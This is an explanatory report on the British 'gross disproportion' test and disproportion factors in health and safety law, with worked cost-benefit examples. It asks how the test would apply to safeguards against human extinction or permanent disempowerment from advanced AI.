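# Disproportion factors when the harm could be human extinction or permanent disempowerment

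## What is a disproportion factor?

A disproportion factor is the highest ratio of cost to expected benefit at which British law still requires a safety precaution. At a factor of three, a firm must fit a guard rail that costs £2.90 for every £1 of harm it is expected to prevent, but may leave out one that costs £3.10. No statute contains this number. Regulators and engineers use it to quantify "gross disproportion", a phrase the judge in a 1949 mining case used to explain what the law means by a "reasonably practicable" precaution.

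### The duty and the test

The general duty is now in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 obliges every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 imposes a similar duty towards people outside the firm whom its work may endanger, with no limit on their number. Risk specialists call the standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, tells new inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"* that the two phrases are interchangeable except in formal legal drafting.

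The test is older than the Act. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, the underground passages miners moved along. According to CASCAIDr's 2017 summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. Lord Justice Asquith said in *Edwards* that the owner must make a computation that weighs the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner succeeds by showing a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

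So the burden is on the owner to prove that the precaution costs far more than it is worth, not just somewhat more. HSE concludes that the duty-holder (whoever owes the duty) has to adopt each measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and that this is not really a matter of balancing costs against benefits.

Inspectors decide most cases without calculation. They ask whether a firm follows the recognised good practice of its trade, and if it does, that is usually enough. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which enforces the same duty at nuclear sites, calls the test primarily qualitative. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its October 2025 guide for inspectors, ONR warns against any case that relies on cost-benefit analysis alone. Calculation matters more where good practice is not enough to decide a case, and HSE's examples are high-hazard industries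 and new technologies with potentially serious consequences.

### The formula

Three quantities go into the calculation. The *sacrifice* is what the precaution costs in money, time and trouble. ONR allows a firm to count profit lost while a plant stands idle, though only for the extra idle time that the precaution causes, and does not allow it to plead that it cannot afford the measure. The *safety benefit* is the harm the precaution can be expected to avert, in money. For fatal accidents it is the fall in the probability of the accident, times the deaths averted if the accident would otherwise have happened, times the value of preventing a fatality (VPF), which is the sum a government uses for averting one expected death. A full analysis adds injuries and the cost of cleaning up. The *disproportion factor* is the ratio of sacrifice to safety benefit above which the precaution stops being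 compulsory. The law then requires a precaution unless

**sacrifice ÷ (risk reduction × deaths averted × VPF) > disproportion factor**

In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross, and that it has no algorithm for deciding this. It reports rules of thumb that put the factor between 2 and 10, depending on who is at risk and how great the risk is.

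### Where the value of preventing a fatality comes from

HSE denies that the VPF is a price on a human life. In *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff quotes HSE's explanation that a VPF of £1,000,000 means an average person would pay about £10 to cut a risk of death by one in a hundred thousand. If 100,000 people each pay £10 for this small reduction in risk, they spend £1 million in total and can expect one fewer death among them.

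Economists once valued a life by the earnings that a death would destroy. This cruder method gave pensioners little value and could give sick pensioners a negative one. Economists now estimate what people are willing to pay for safety, but neither way of doing this works very well. One is to study behaviour, such as the extra wages that dangerous jobs command. Wolff cites a list of such studies whose estimates range from $0.7 million to $16.3 million per life in 1997 dollars. The other is to ask people directly, but they answer erratically about tiny probabilities and sometimes offer the same sum for a large reduction in risk as for a small one.

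The economist Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues found a way around this problem. They asked people how much it would be worth to avoid a road accident that put them in hospital but from which they recovered fully. Then they asked what risk of death would be as bad as certainly having that accident. If someone values avoiding the accident at £10,000 and would accept up to a one-in-a-hundred risk of death instead, the implied VPF is £1 million. Wolff objects that this assumes attitudes to risk are linear, so that avoiding a risk a thousand times greater is worth a thousand times more. He imagines a game of Russian roulette in which a person might accept £1 to take a one-in-two-million chance of death but refuse £1 million to take a one-in-two chance. It is hard to call that person irrational.

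The government still needs a figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost and £570,000 is financial costs such as lost output and legal expenses. HSE recommends using the total for most cost-benefit work and testing how much the result changes when the figure is varied.

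### A valve at a chemical plant

For example, a pipe at a plant might burst and release toxic gas. The chance of a release that kills five workers is 1 in 5,000 a year. An automatic shut-off valve would lower the chance to 1 in 20,000 a year and last twenty years.

The risk reduction is 1/5,000 minus 1/20,000, or 0.00015 a year. Multiplying this by five deaths and twenty years gives 0.015 expected deaths averted. At £2,264,000 per death averted, the safety benefit is about £34,000.

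Now suppose the valve costs £80,000 if the firm fits it during a planned shutdown, and £200,000 if the plant has to shut down just to fit it, because the firm then also loses £120,000 of profit. The ratios of sacrifice to benefit are 2.4 and 5.9.

| Disproportion factor | Most the firm must spend | Valve at £80,000 | Valve at £200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £34,000 | Not required | Not required |
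| 3 | £102,000 | Required | Not required |
| 10 | £340,000 | Required | Required |

Discounting the later years at 1.5 per cent, the effective rate HSE gives for health and safety benefits, reduces the £34,000 to about £29,000. This does not change any of these verdicts, though several of them depend on which factor is used.

### Risk and risk reduction

Regulators take the "quantum of risk" that Asquith spoke of placing on the scale to mean the reduction in risk that a measure could achieve, although the phrase could be read as the whole risk. In a cost-benefit analysis, HSE counts risk as a benefit only "in so far as it is being reduced", and ONR likewise weighs the sacrifice against the reduction.

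The distinction can reverse the answer. Suppose an engineer at the same plant proposes a second valve behind the first, also for £80,000. Because whatever jams one valve will often jam the other, the second lowers the chance of a fatal release only from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 25,000 a year. Over twenty years that averts 0.001 expected deaths, worth £2,264. The ratio of cost to benefit is 35, so the firm can refuse even at a factor of ten. But if the engineer counts all 0.005 expected deaths that remain after the first valve, including the 0.004 that the second would not prevent, the benefit appears to be £11,320. The ratio falls to 7, and the second valve appears compulsory at a factor of ten.

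In the formula, the safety benefit depends on the reduction in risk, but the size of the initial risk also matters because it helps determine the disproportion factor. HSE advises that the larger the initial risk, the greater the disproportion a duty-holder may have to bear.

One of HSE's own illustrations leaves out probability. HSE says that spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, and that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate. The second judgement depends on how likely the explosion is. If the chance is one in a million a year and the measure removes it entirely for thirty years, the safety benefit is about £10,000 and the ratio of cost to benefit is nearly 100. HSE presumably has a likelier explosion in mind, but it gives only the number of people who could die.

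### Why the scale tilts towards safety

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses a factor of one: do whatever is worth at least what it costs, and nothing else. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, set out to resolve the apparent conflict between that rule and the gross disproportion test, under which a firm may have to buy safety for much more than its measured worth. (This is the same Jones-Lee who helped to devise the road-accident survey.)

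The conflict is real, because a factor of three with a VPF of £2.26 million gives the same results as a factor of one with a VPF of £6.8 million. If the VPF already captures what people would pay for safety, an economist can fairly complain that the factor makes society pay three times what its members would choose to pay. A defender of the factor has to identify something that the measured benefit leaves out.

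The most natural candidate for justifying a disproportion factor is error in the estimates, and Jones-Lee and Aven list uncertainties among the subjects of their paper. The firm usually does the calculation, and it gains if the estimated risk is low and the estimated cost is high. Its model of the plant will also omit accidents that nobody thought of. If estimates of the benefit tend to be too small by a factor of two or three, a disproportion factor of two or three only restores the answer that an accurate cost-benefit analysis would have given. Another possible reason is that the people who bear the risk are often not the people who save the money, so a decision whose costs and benefits balance for society as a whole can still leave the worker under the roof worse off.

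A disproportion factor is compatible with cost-benefit analysis if it is meant to correct for error, but this justifies only a factor about as large as the likely error. If the analyst has already chosen cautious figures throughout, adding the factor counts the same caution twice. A factor of a hundred or a thousand would need either evidence of errors that large or some other argument.

Some lawyers also oppose the tilt. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, recalls that in 2011 a Supreme Court judge described the gross disproportion test as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In November 2025, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended that the law simply require what is proportionate. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government acknowledged that no statute defines "grossly disproportionate" and promised to define it,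 consulting by the summer and making final changes before the end of 2026. The wider programme has slipped, and in September Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that some clarifications, including ones on risk definitions, were more than 90 days late.

### When the harm is everyone

Regulators also sort risks by size into three bands: broadly acceptable, like the risks of daily travel; tolerable, which society puts up with for some benefit; and intolerable, where regulators expect the duty-holder to reduce the risk or stop the activity almost whatever the cost. The duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable applies in all three bands, but regulators insist on it most strongly for the largest risks.

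Courts and regulators developed these ideas for roof falls, gas leaks and, in the most extreme cases, reactor accidents. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause far greater harms. *Extinction* means the death of every human being, leaving no descendants. *Permanent disempowerment* means that humanity survives but has permanently lost the power to decide its own future.

Each term of the formula is hard to fill in for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The deaths averted might include only people now alive, or also people who would otherwise have been born later, and the Edwards judgment gives no guidance on which to count. The VPF comes from what people would pay for small cuts in their own risk, in a world that would carry on without them. Wolff doubts that it suits even a reactor accident that kills 100,000 people once in 100,000 years, though the expected toll is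 the same as that of a hazard that kills one person every year. If disempowerment kills no one, the formula as it stands gives a safety benefit of zero.

If the disproportion factor stays at ten, human extinction gets the same multiplier as a serious industrial accident. If the factor keeps rising with the severity of the harm, it may grow without limit, and then no sacrifice to prevent extinction would be too great, however little it reduced the risk. Asquith's test assumes that a mine owner can sometimes show that the sacrifice is too great. It is unclear whether anyone could show this when the risk is to all of humanity, and if so, how large the sacrifice would have to be.

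## How does the factor rise with severity, and where does it stop?

Most of the figures in British guidance go back to evidence that John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, gave in the 1980s to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. Locke suggested a factor of up to three for workers. For members of the public, he suggested about two if their risk is low and about ten if it is high. HSE records that its nuclear inspectors started from these figures and that its inspectors of other hazardous installations used similar ones. ONR still cites Locke in its October 2025 guide.

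On these figures, whether the firm has to fit a safety measure depends on who would die as well as how many. In the chemical plant example, the £200,000 valve costs 5.9 times its benefit. The firm can refuse to fit it if the five people in danger are workers, because their factor stops at three, but has to fit it if they are neighbours whose risk counts as high. A plausible reason for the difference is that workers usually know about the hazard and earn a living from it, while neighbours often do neither.

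### Ten as a floor and ten as a ceiling

HSE was more specific in two circulars for its inspectors of chemical works and other major hazards. It has since withdrawn both, so they are evidence of its past reasoning, not its current requirements.

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (SPC/Permissioning/39) gives a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to the broadly acceptable region, and "at least 10" at the edge of the intolerable region. HSE explained that it hesitated between 1 and 2 because estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so an inspector can hardly tell a ratio of 1 from a ratio of 2.

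Ten is a minimum in that circular but a tentative maximum in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (SPC/Permissioning/37), which covers sites under the major accident regulations. There, HSE wrote that an upper value of ten "has been suggested" and that the way the factor changes with risk "is still unclear". HSE thought the factor was in effect very high or infinite in the intolerable region, but accepted that the test does not really apply there. The two circulars contradict each other about ten, and no court or regulator has settled which is right or fixed a ceiling.

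How the factor rises between its endpoints matters as much as the endpoints themselves. For members of the public, HSE puts the edge of the broadly acceptable region at a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death a year and the edge of the intolerable region at 1 in 10,000, limits that ONR repeats in its consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Suppose the factor is 1 at the lower edge and 10 at the upper, and someone's risk is 1 in 100,000. If the factor rises in a straight line with the risk, it is only 1.8 for that person. If it rises by the same amount every time the risk goes up tenfold, it is 5.5. A precaution that costs four times its benefit is therefore compulsory only on the second assumption. HSE left everything between the two edges to professional judgement.

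These limits also don't depend on how many people are in danger. If a hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, each person's risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. A badly run warehouse that threatens only the family next door can expose them to the same risk. When the factor is based on individual risk, both hazards get a factor of about ten.

Severity therefore has to affect the factor through societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. HSE told its inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately and to require a measure if either made it reasonably practicable. It also promised to give more weight to consequences where a hazard could do severe harm, such as a major explosion in a built-up area, but did not say how much. However, according to the COMAH circular, HSE's policy at that time was not to enforce improvements justified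 by societal risk alone, and it expected firms to make the cheaper ones voluntarily.

HSE could respond to a grave worst case and poor evidence without raising the factor. Its inspectors were to invoke the precautionary principle if there was good reason to think that serious harm might occur, even if the chance was remote, and if the science was too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure with confidence. "Good reason" could be empirical evidence or just a plausible account of how the harm would happen. The size of the factor then hardly matters, because the cost-benefit analysis no longer decides whether to take the measure.

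### Goose's formula

HSE has never adopted an algorithm for the factor, but one of its engineers published one. Goose (2006), in *Gross disproportion, step by step*, wrote in his own name after almost thirty years in safety work, including a spell as head of the specialists who assess chemical sites for the regulator. His formula is

**disproportion factor = (how bad × how risky × how variable) + 3**

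In the version that Goose preferred, each of the three terms is a base-10 logarithm, which is 1 for ten, 2 for a hundred, 3 for a thousand and so on:

- *How bad* is the logarithm of the average number of deaths per accident.
- *How risky* is the logarithm of 100,000 times the expected number of deaths per year.
- *How variable* is the logarithm of the death toll in the worst accident divided by the average death toll.

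Any term that comes out below 1 goes up to 1, so the factor is never less than 4.

Goose tried this formula on a plant with two 80-tonne tanks of chlorine, using accident scenarios from earlier HSE research. An accident would occur about once in 380 years, and accidents would kill an average of 0.00659 people a year. That is only 2.52 deaths per accident, because most of the accidents are small leaks, but the worst would kill 4,515. The logarithm of 2.52 is 0.4, so *how bad* is raised to its minimum of 1. *How risky* is the logarithm of 659, the average number of deaths per 100,000 years, or 2.8. *How variable* is the logarithm of (4,515 / 2.52), or 3.3. The product of the three is a little over 9, and adding 3 gives a factor of about 12.

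Goose also offered a banded version, in which each term is scored 1, 2 or 3. The average toll, for example, scores 2 above 10 deaths and 3 above 100, and the other terms have their own thresholds. This version also gives the chlorine plant a factor of 12, while a steeper version of the logarithmic formula gives it 19. Goose preferred the gentler logarithmic formula partly because it produced fewer factors above ten. He had read HSE's published guidance as meaning that such factors are unlikely but possible, and he adjusted his formula to match, so its agreement with the rule of thumb doesn't independently support the rule.

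The formula has oddities that Goose did not hide. The number of deaths affects both *how bad* and *how risky*, a double counting that he said was intentional. Deaths also count a third time, in the safety benefit that the factor multiplies. The factor also depends on how the analyst divides up the plant. Under the banded version, the two chlorine tanks alone get a factor of 21, but the whole plant, including the tanks, gets only 12 because the small pipe leaks lower the average death toll. Goose claimed no "underlying scientific truth" for any of his options, only that practitioners could use them.

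### The formula at eight billion deaths

Goose applied his formula to chlorine and liquefied gas, where the worst accident killed a few thousand people. The mathematics also works for larger death tolls, so this report extends the formula to them to find out whether a factor that rises with severity must rise without limit. Goose did not propose this extension and might well reject it.

If a single event has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 820,000 a year. *How bad* is the logarithm of 8.2 billion, or 9.9. *How risky* is the logarithm of 82 billion, or 10.9. Since the event has only one possible outcome, the worst toll equals the average toll and *how variable* is 1. The product of the three is 108, and the factor is 111.

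| Hazard | Average deaths per accident | Expected deaths per year | How bad | How risky | How variable | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas release before the shut-off valve | 5 | 0.001 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Chlorine plant | 2.52 | 0.00659 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Extinction at 1 in 10,000 a year | 8.2 billion | 820,000 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 1 | 111 |

From the top row to the bottom, the death toll grows more than a billionfold, but the factor grows only 22-fold. The factor also changes slowly with probability. For extinction, it would be 131 at a chance of 1 in 100 a year and 91 at 1 in 1,000,000. If the world's population doubled, the factor would rise by about 6. Under the banded version, human extinction gets a factor of 12, the same as the chlorine plant, because every toll over 100 deaths falls in the top band.

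So a factor can keep rising with severity and still stay modest. The logarithmic version has no ceiling, but it would take an absurdly large number of deaths to reach a factor of even 1,000. If the test requires enormous sacrifices to prevent extinction, that will be almost entirely because of the safety benefit, which counts each of the 8.2 billion deaths at the full value of preventing a fatality.

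Raising the multiplier for extinction from 10 to 111 affects the test as much as finding that a precaution lowers the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 9,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. Estimates of the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe often differ by much more than that.

However, the factor of 111 is not a finding about extinction. A different hazard might cause an accident about once a century that usually kills around 200 people, but with a 1 in 100 million chance each year of killing everyone. Expected deaths would be 84 a year, roughly a ten-thousandth of the figure for the event in the table. Yet Goose's preferred formula gives this hazard a factor of 166, because the gap between the average and the worst outcome is so wide. Extra caution about variable hazards makes sense for toxic gas, which the wind may carry away from a town or straight into it. It is hard to see why the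 addition of minor accidents should give a smaller chance of extinction a larger multiplier.

More fundamentally, a factor meant to correct for error should be about as large as the error. The logarithm of the death toll doesn't show how much analysts overestimate or underestimate the benefit of preventing extinction.

### Extra weight for many deaths at once

Goose's logarithms are a mild form of what risk analysts call scale aversion, which counts one large accident as worse than the same number of separate deaths. A common method is to raise the death toll to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.4, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 15,800 deaths, or about 16 for each actual death.

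A power grows much faster than a logarithm. With the same power of 1.4, an event that killed 8.2 billion people would count as about 76 trillion deaths, or more than 9,000 for each victim. With a power of 2, each victim would count 8.2 billion times. Regulators who wrote this kind of weighting into the test would be applying a huge multiplier to an already huge number of deaths in the case of extinction.

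By contrast, HSE moved away from giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people. Its tools for assessing chemical sites produced two measures of societal risk, a "risk integral" and the expected number of deaths per year. In the COMAH circular, HSE told inspectors to base their judgements on expected deaths, because recent research had questioned explicit scale aversion.

A fixed budget shows the case against scale aversion most clearly. Suppose a regulator can spend £10 million either on preventing ten expected deaths in accidents that kill one person at a time, or on preventing eight expected deaths in disasters that kill 1,000 at a time. If every death counts equally, the regulator prevents the ten. If each accident's death toll is raised to the power of 1.4, the eight count as about 127, so the regulator chooses to prevent the disasters, and on average two more people die.

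*Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), a study for HSE, investigated a question close to whether people want to pay more to avoid dying in a disaster. In focus groups, the researchers asked 78 participants to choose between small increases in two risks of death, first without naming the causes and then with the causes named. Comparing the answers separated the effect of dread from the effect of how common the risk was. People did dread train accidents and fires in public places, but these are unlikely ways to die, and people put less value on reducing a risk that is already very low. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and the researchers recommended the same value per death for all the accidents they had studied.

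A second team in the same project asked people to answer as citizens deciding public priorities. The respondents gave clear priority to preventing rail deaths over preventing car users' deaths. Much of this preference was about blame, since the questions described car drivers as mainly responsible for their own deaths and rail passengers as blameless. When the team used its model to predict the answers for car users who were not at fault, preventing a rail death was worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing a car user's death. People killed by a technology they had no part in building would also be blameless, but a 16 per cent premium would scarcely change the result of the test.

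Michael Spackman, who reviewed the literature for the project, thought the scale of an accident might matter to people as citizens but be less central when they think about their own safety. This fits a value of preventing a fatality that is based on people's concern for their own safety, since someone who dies in a crash loses no more if 99 others die too. None of this research covered the end of humanity, and evidence about train crashes may not carry over. But the evidence does remove one argument for a steep factor, which is that people already want one for ordinary disasters.

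A better defence of scale aversion is that a thousand deaths in one town can close its schools and overwhelm its hospitals, while a thousand deaths scattered across the country would not. An analyst can estimate this extra loss and add it to the safety benefit, as ONR already expects for clean-up costs and other off-site socio-economic harm. Likewise, if extinction destroys something of value beyond 8.2 billion lives, the analyst should say what that is and count it as a benefit of preventing extinction, because readers can't check a value hidden in the multiplier.

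HSE did allow for considerations that are hard to quantify, under the name of societal concern, which meant societal risk together with society's reaction to the event, such as public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator. Inspectors could also take account of vulnerable people near a site, and the COMAH circular allowed them to raise the factor where there were hospitals or many children or elderly people nearby. But HSE generally expected firms to deal only with societal risk in their own calculations, because it had considered the other elements when it designed the regulations. Much of the idea doesn't apply to extinction, since there would be no public or regulator afterwards, but people could still feel concern beforehand.

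### Proportionality in the 2025 and 2026 reforms

Since late 2025 the argument in Britain has been more about whether to have a disproportion factor than about how high it should go. Ministers and regulators now prefer the word "proportionate", and they apply it both to the evidence a firm has to produce and to the money it has to spend.

The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles drawn up with the nuclear industry and its regulators, is mostly about evidence. The government reminded industry and regulators that the law does not oblige an operator to minimise or remove every risk whatever the expense. It asked them to match the effort put into demonstrating safety to the size of the risk, and to agree when "enough evidence is enough". It also warned that cautious assumptions can accumulate across an assessment until the result bears little relation to the actual risk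 of harm. The principles add no new requirements and contain no disproportion factor.

ONR similarly proposes in its draft safety assessment principles that the demonstration of safety should be more rigorous the higher the risk. Where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, the hazard itself should set the level of rigour. ONR leaves how to interpret the case law on ALARP to its other guidance, currently the guide that cites Locke. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the consultation closed on 18 September and ONR expected to publish the final version in December.

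The draft has a measure of societal risk, but its only threshold is 100 deaths, so an accident that kills 100 people and one that kills 100 million both count as "100 or more". For the most serious reactor accidents, ONR relies on what it calls practical elimination instead of a ratio. The operator should show that any sequence leading to a large or early release of radioactive material is either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. ONR accepts that a full demonstration may not be proportionate for every facility, but an operator does not meet the standard by showing that the next precaution would cost more than ten times its benefit.

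The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce made the proposal that would affect spending most. In its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) wrote that the industry had come to read the rule as setting a factor of 10 where ONR considers a risk unacceptable and a factor of 1 where it considers the risk broadly acceptable. Fingleton called Britain an outlier because other countries do not use gross disproportion at all, and found the case law inconsistent. Lawyers disagree about whether the Supreme Court's 2011 criticism of the test is binding. The think tank Policy Exchange similarly complains that the rule forces nuclear plant builders to replace straightforward cost-benefit analysis with ratios of 10 to 1 and 2 to 1.

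Fingleton's replacement test of proportionality would include the nature and likelihood of the hazard, the cost, time and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. It would also explicitly include severity, as the scale of the potential impact in terms of both "the degree of harm and the numbers of individuals" who might foreseeably be affected. Nail reports that his law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed a test that was the same in substance.

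In March 2026 the UK government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle. Ministers told Parliament that an expert panel would review how regulators and industry interpret the bands of tolerable risk, and that the government would clarify how proportionality applies to nuclear work without reducing protection for workers or the public. The government expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 if legislation allows (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). In September, Wangmo reported that the Centre for British Progress judged that only 10 of the 47 had made significant progress.

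For an ordinary precaution, the change could decide whether it is required. A firm that must now spend up to ten times the benefit on a serious public risk might have to spend little more than the benefit itself. For a precaution against extinction, a tenfold cut in the multiplier is small compared with the number of people at risk, which remains a factor on Fingleton's list. But the list gives no weights, so a court would have to decide how much the death of everyone adds to the case for a costly measure, and how much the desirability of the activity counts against it.

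## What does the test require if only people alive today are counted?

A court could apply the existing formula to the death of everyone alive without changing the law. Suppose a safeguard on an advanced AI system lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8.2 billion people alive, it averts 8,200 expected deaths. At the £2,264,000 that HSE recommends for a fatal injury, the safety benefit is about £18.6 billion. A disproportion factor of ten would oblige the developer to spend up to £186 billion, which is a huge sum for a one-in-a-million improvement but still a limited one.

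The calculation assumes it is valid to multiply a value derived from small personal risks up to the whole species, which is open to dispute. HSE's figure also includes financial costs, such as recruiting a replacement, that would not arise after extinction. Counting only the human cost reduces the benefit to £13.9 billion.

### A £5 billion safeguard

Now suppose the safeguard costs £5 billion. Whether the developer has to pay for it depends on whose deaths the analyst counts.

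| Lives counted | Expected deaths averted | Safety benefit | Most the developer must spend at a factor of 10 | Cost of the safeguard ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 8,200 | £18.6 billion | £186 billion | 0.27 |
| The UK's 69 million people | 69 | £156 million | £1.56 billion | 32 |

If everyone counts, the safeguard is worth nearly four times what it costs, so the developer must install it even with a disproportion factor of one. If only people in the UK count, the safeguard costs 32 times what it is worth, and the developer can refuse to install it. Any factor from one to ten gives the same result in each case, so the long argument about where in that range the factor should lie doesn't matter here.

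Extending Goose's formula to a hazard with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 69 million people gives a factor of about 72, which would make the safeguard compulsory on the British count as well. But the factor of 72 is no better supported than the factor of 111 for the whole world.

### Whom the British duty protects

Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gives employers a duty to "persons not in his employment who may be affected", whatever their nationality or residence. A tourist who walks past a badly run chemical plant has the same protection as the people who live next to it.

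It is less clear whether the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gives someone in Lagos any protection from a company in London. The question rarely arises with hazards such as roof falls and gas leaks, because they kill people nearby. Section 84 allows the government to extend parts of the Act outside Great Britain by Order, and the Order can cover people "whether or not they are British subjects". The company's lawyer could argue that Parliament would not have needed this power if the Act already protected people abroad. The regulator's lawyer could reply that section 84 is about work done abroad, whereas this company does its work in London and a person in Lagos is plainly someone whom it may affect.

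The rules for the government's own decisions are more explicit. *The Green Book (2026)* tells officials to count the costs and benefits to UK society, which it defines as all UK residents. They may sometimes include people overseas, such as service personnel posted abroad, and for foreign aid they count the effects on the recipient country. Regulations also need an appraisal on this basis. A minister proposing to make the £5 billion safeguard mandatory would therefore start from a benefit of £156 million, even if a court would hold that the general duty already covers all 8.2 billion people.

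The minister could get around this. The UK government forbids officials to reject a proposal just because its measured benefits are less than its costs, since the proposal may have important benefits that they cannot value in money. It gives national security as an example, and officials usually assess defence proposals by comparing the costs of different ways to reach the same goal. They could treat protection against extinction in the same way, but they would then no longer be using the formula to decide whether £5 billion is too much.

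There is a reasonable case for counting only deaths in Britain, because British taxpayers or customers will probably bear the cost and the VPF is based on what people in Britain would pay for their own safety. A worldwide VPF derived in the same way would be lower, since people in poorer countries can afford to pay less. But even if it were a tenth of the British figure, the safeguard would cost only 2.7 times its benefit, and a disproportion factor of three would make it compulsory. It is also hard to justify ignoring deaths abroad when a British company creates the danger.

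The safeguard fails the test when only UK residents are counted because the UK pays the whole cost of protecting everyone. If every country paid in proportion to its population, the UK would pay £42 million of the £5 billion, for a benefit to its own residents of £156 million.

### What a country could spend on its own citizens

People applied the value of life to extinction well before AI became the main worry. According to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the American judge Richard Posner in *Catastrophe* (2004) and Jason Matheny in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) both used it to show that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid such risks.

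In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley follow Posner in using cost-benefit analysis. They cite Matheny as an example of a different method, which calculates cost-effectiveness on the assumptions of longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, and then compares the result with thresholds from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They object that governments that funded every project that passed this test would spend more than most of their citizens would accept. Shulman and Thornley want to show that the case for spending much more than governments do now holds even if future generations count for nothing.

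The calculation begins with the risk to Americans. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics. He also put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these disasters is about 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant.

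Shulman and Thornley count any event that kills at least 5 billion people as a global catastrophe. They expect the world's population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so an American has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying if one happens. After allowing for people who will die of something else first, they estimate that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

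Next they list measures that the US government could fund, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. The listed costs add up to about $320 billion over ten years, and they use $400 billion to be safe. Most of the money is for biology, including $176 billion to continue the Biden administration's pandemic plans for a decade and $122 billion for a network that would look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their estimate but only about $10 billion of the cost.

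They assume that the whole package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save an expected 181,500 of the country's 330 million people. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation recommends, so the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume the government pays all the costs now but the benefit arrives only in ten years, and discount the benefit at 7 per cent a year. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

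These choices are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. At the Department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit of that reduction is about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost.

In British terms, the package has a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.62 on the cautious figures, and a factor of ten would justify spending about $6.5 trillion on it. This differs from the British count partly because American officials put a higher value on a life, with the Department's main figure roughly four times HSE's. If a British court used the Department's figure, the £5 billion safeguard would cost about eight times its benefit to UK residents instead of 32 times, and a developer subject to a factor of ten would have to pay for it.

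### Why this might satisfy longtermists

Shulman and Thornley argue that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. Many of the best ways to prevent extinction are also cheap ways to save people alive now, so both governments would fund them. The longtermist government would also fund measures that fail a cost-benefit test, but Shulman and Thornley expect these to reduce the risk only a little further.

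One reason is that adopting one safeguard often reduces the benefit of adding another. In the paper's example, there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Whichever the government buys first lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but the other then lowers it by only 0.25.

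Some measures, such as a refuge where a small group could survive and rebuild civilisation, would do little for most people alive now. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges out of what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges.

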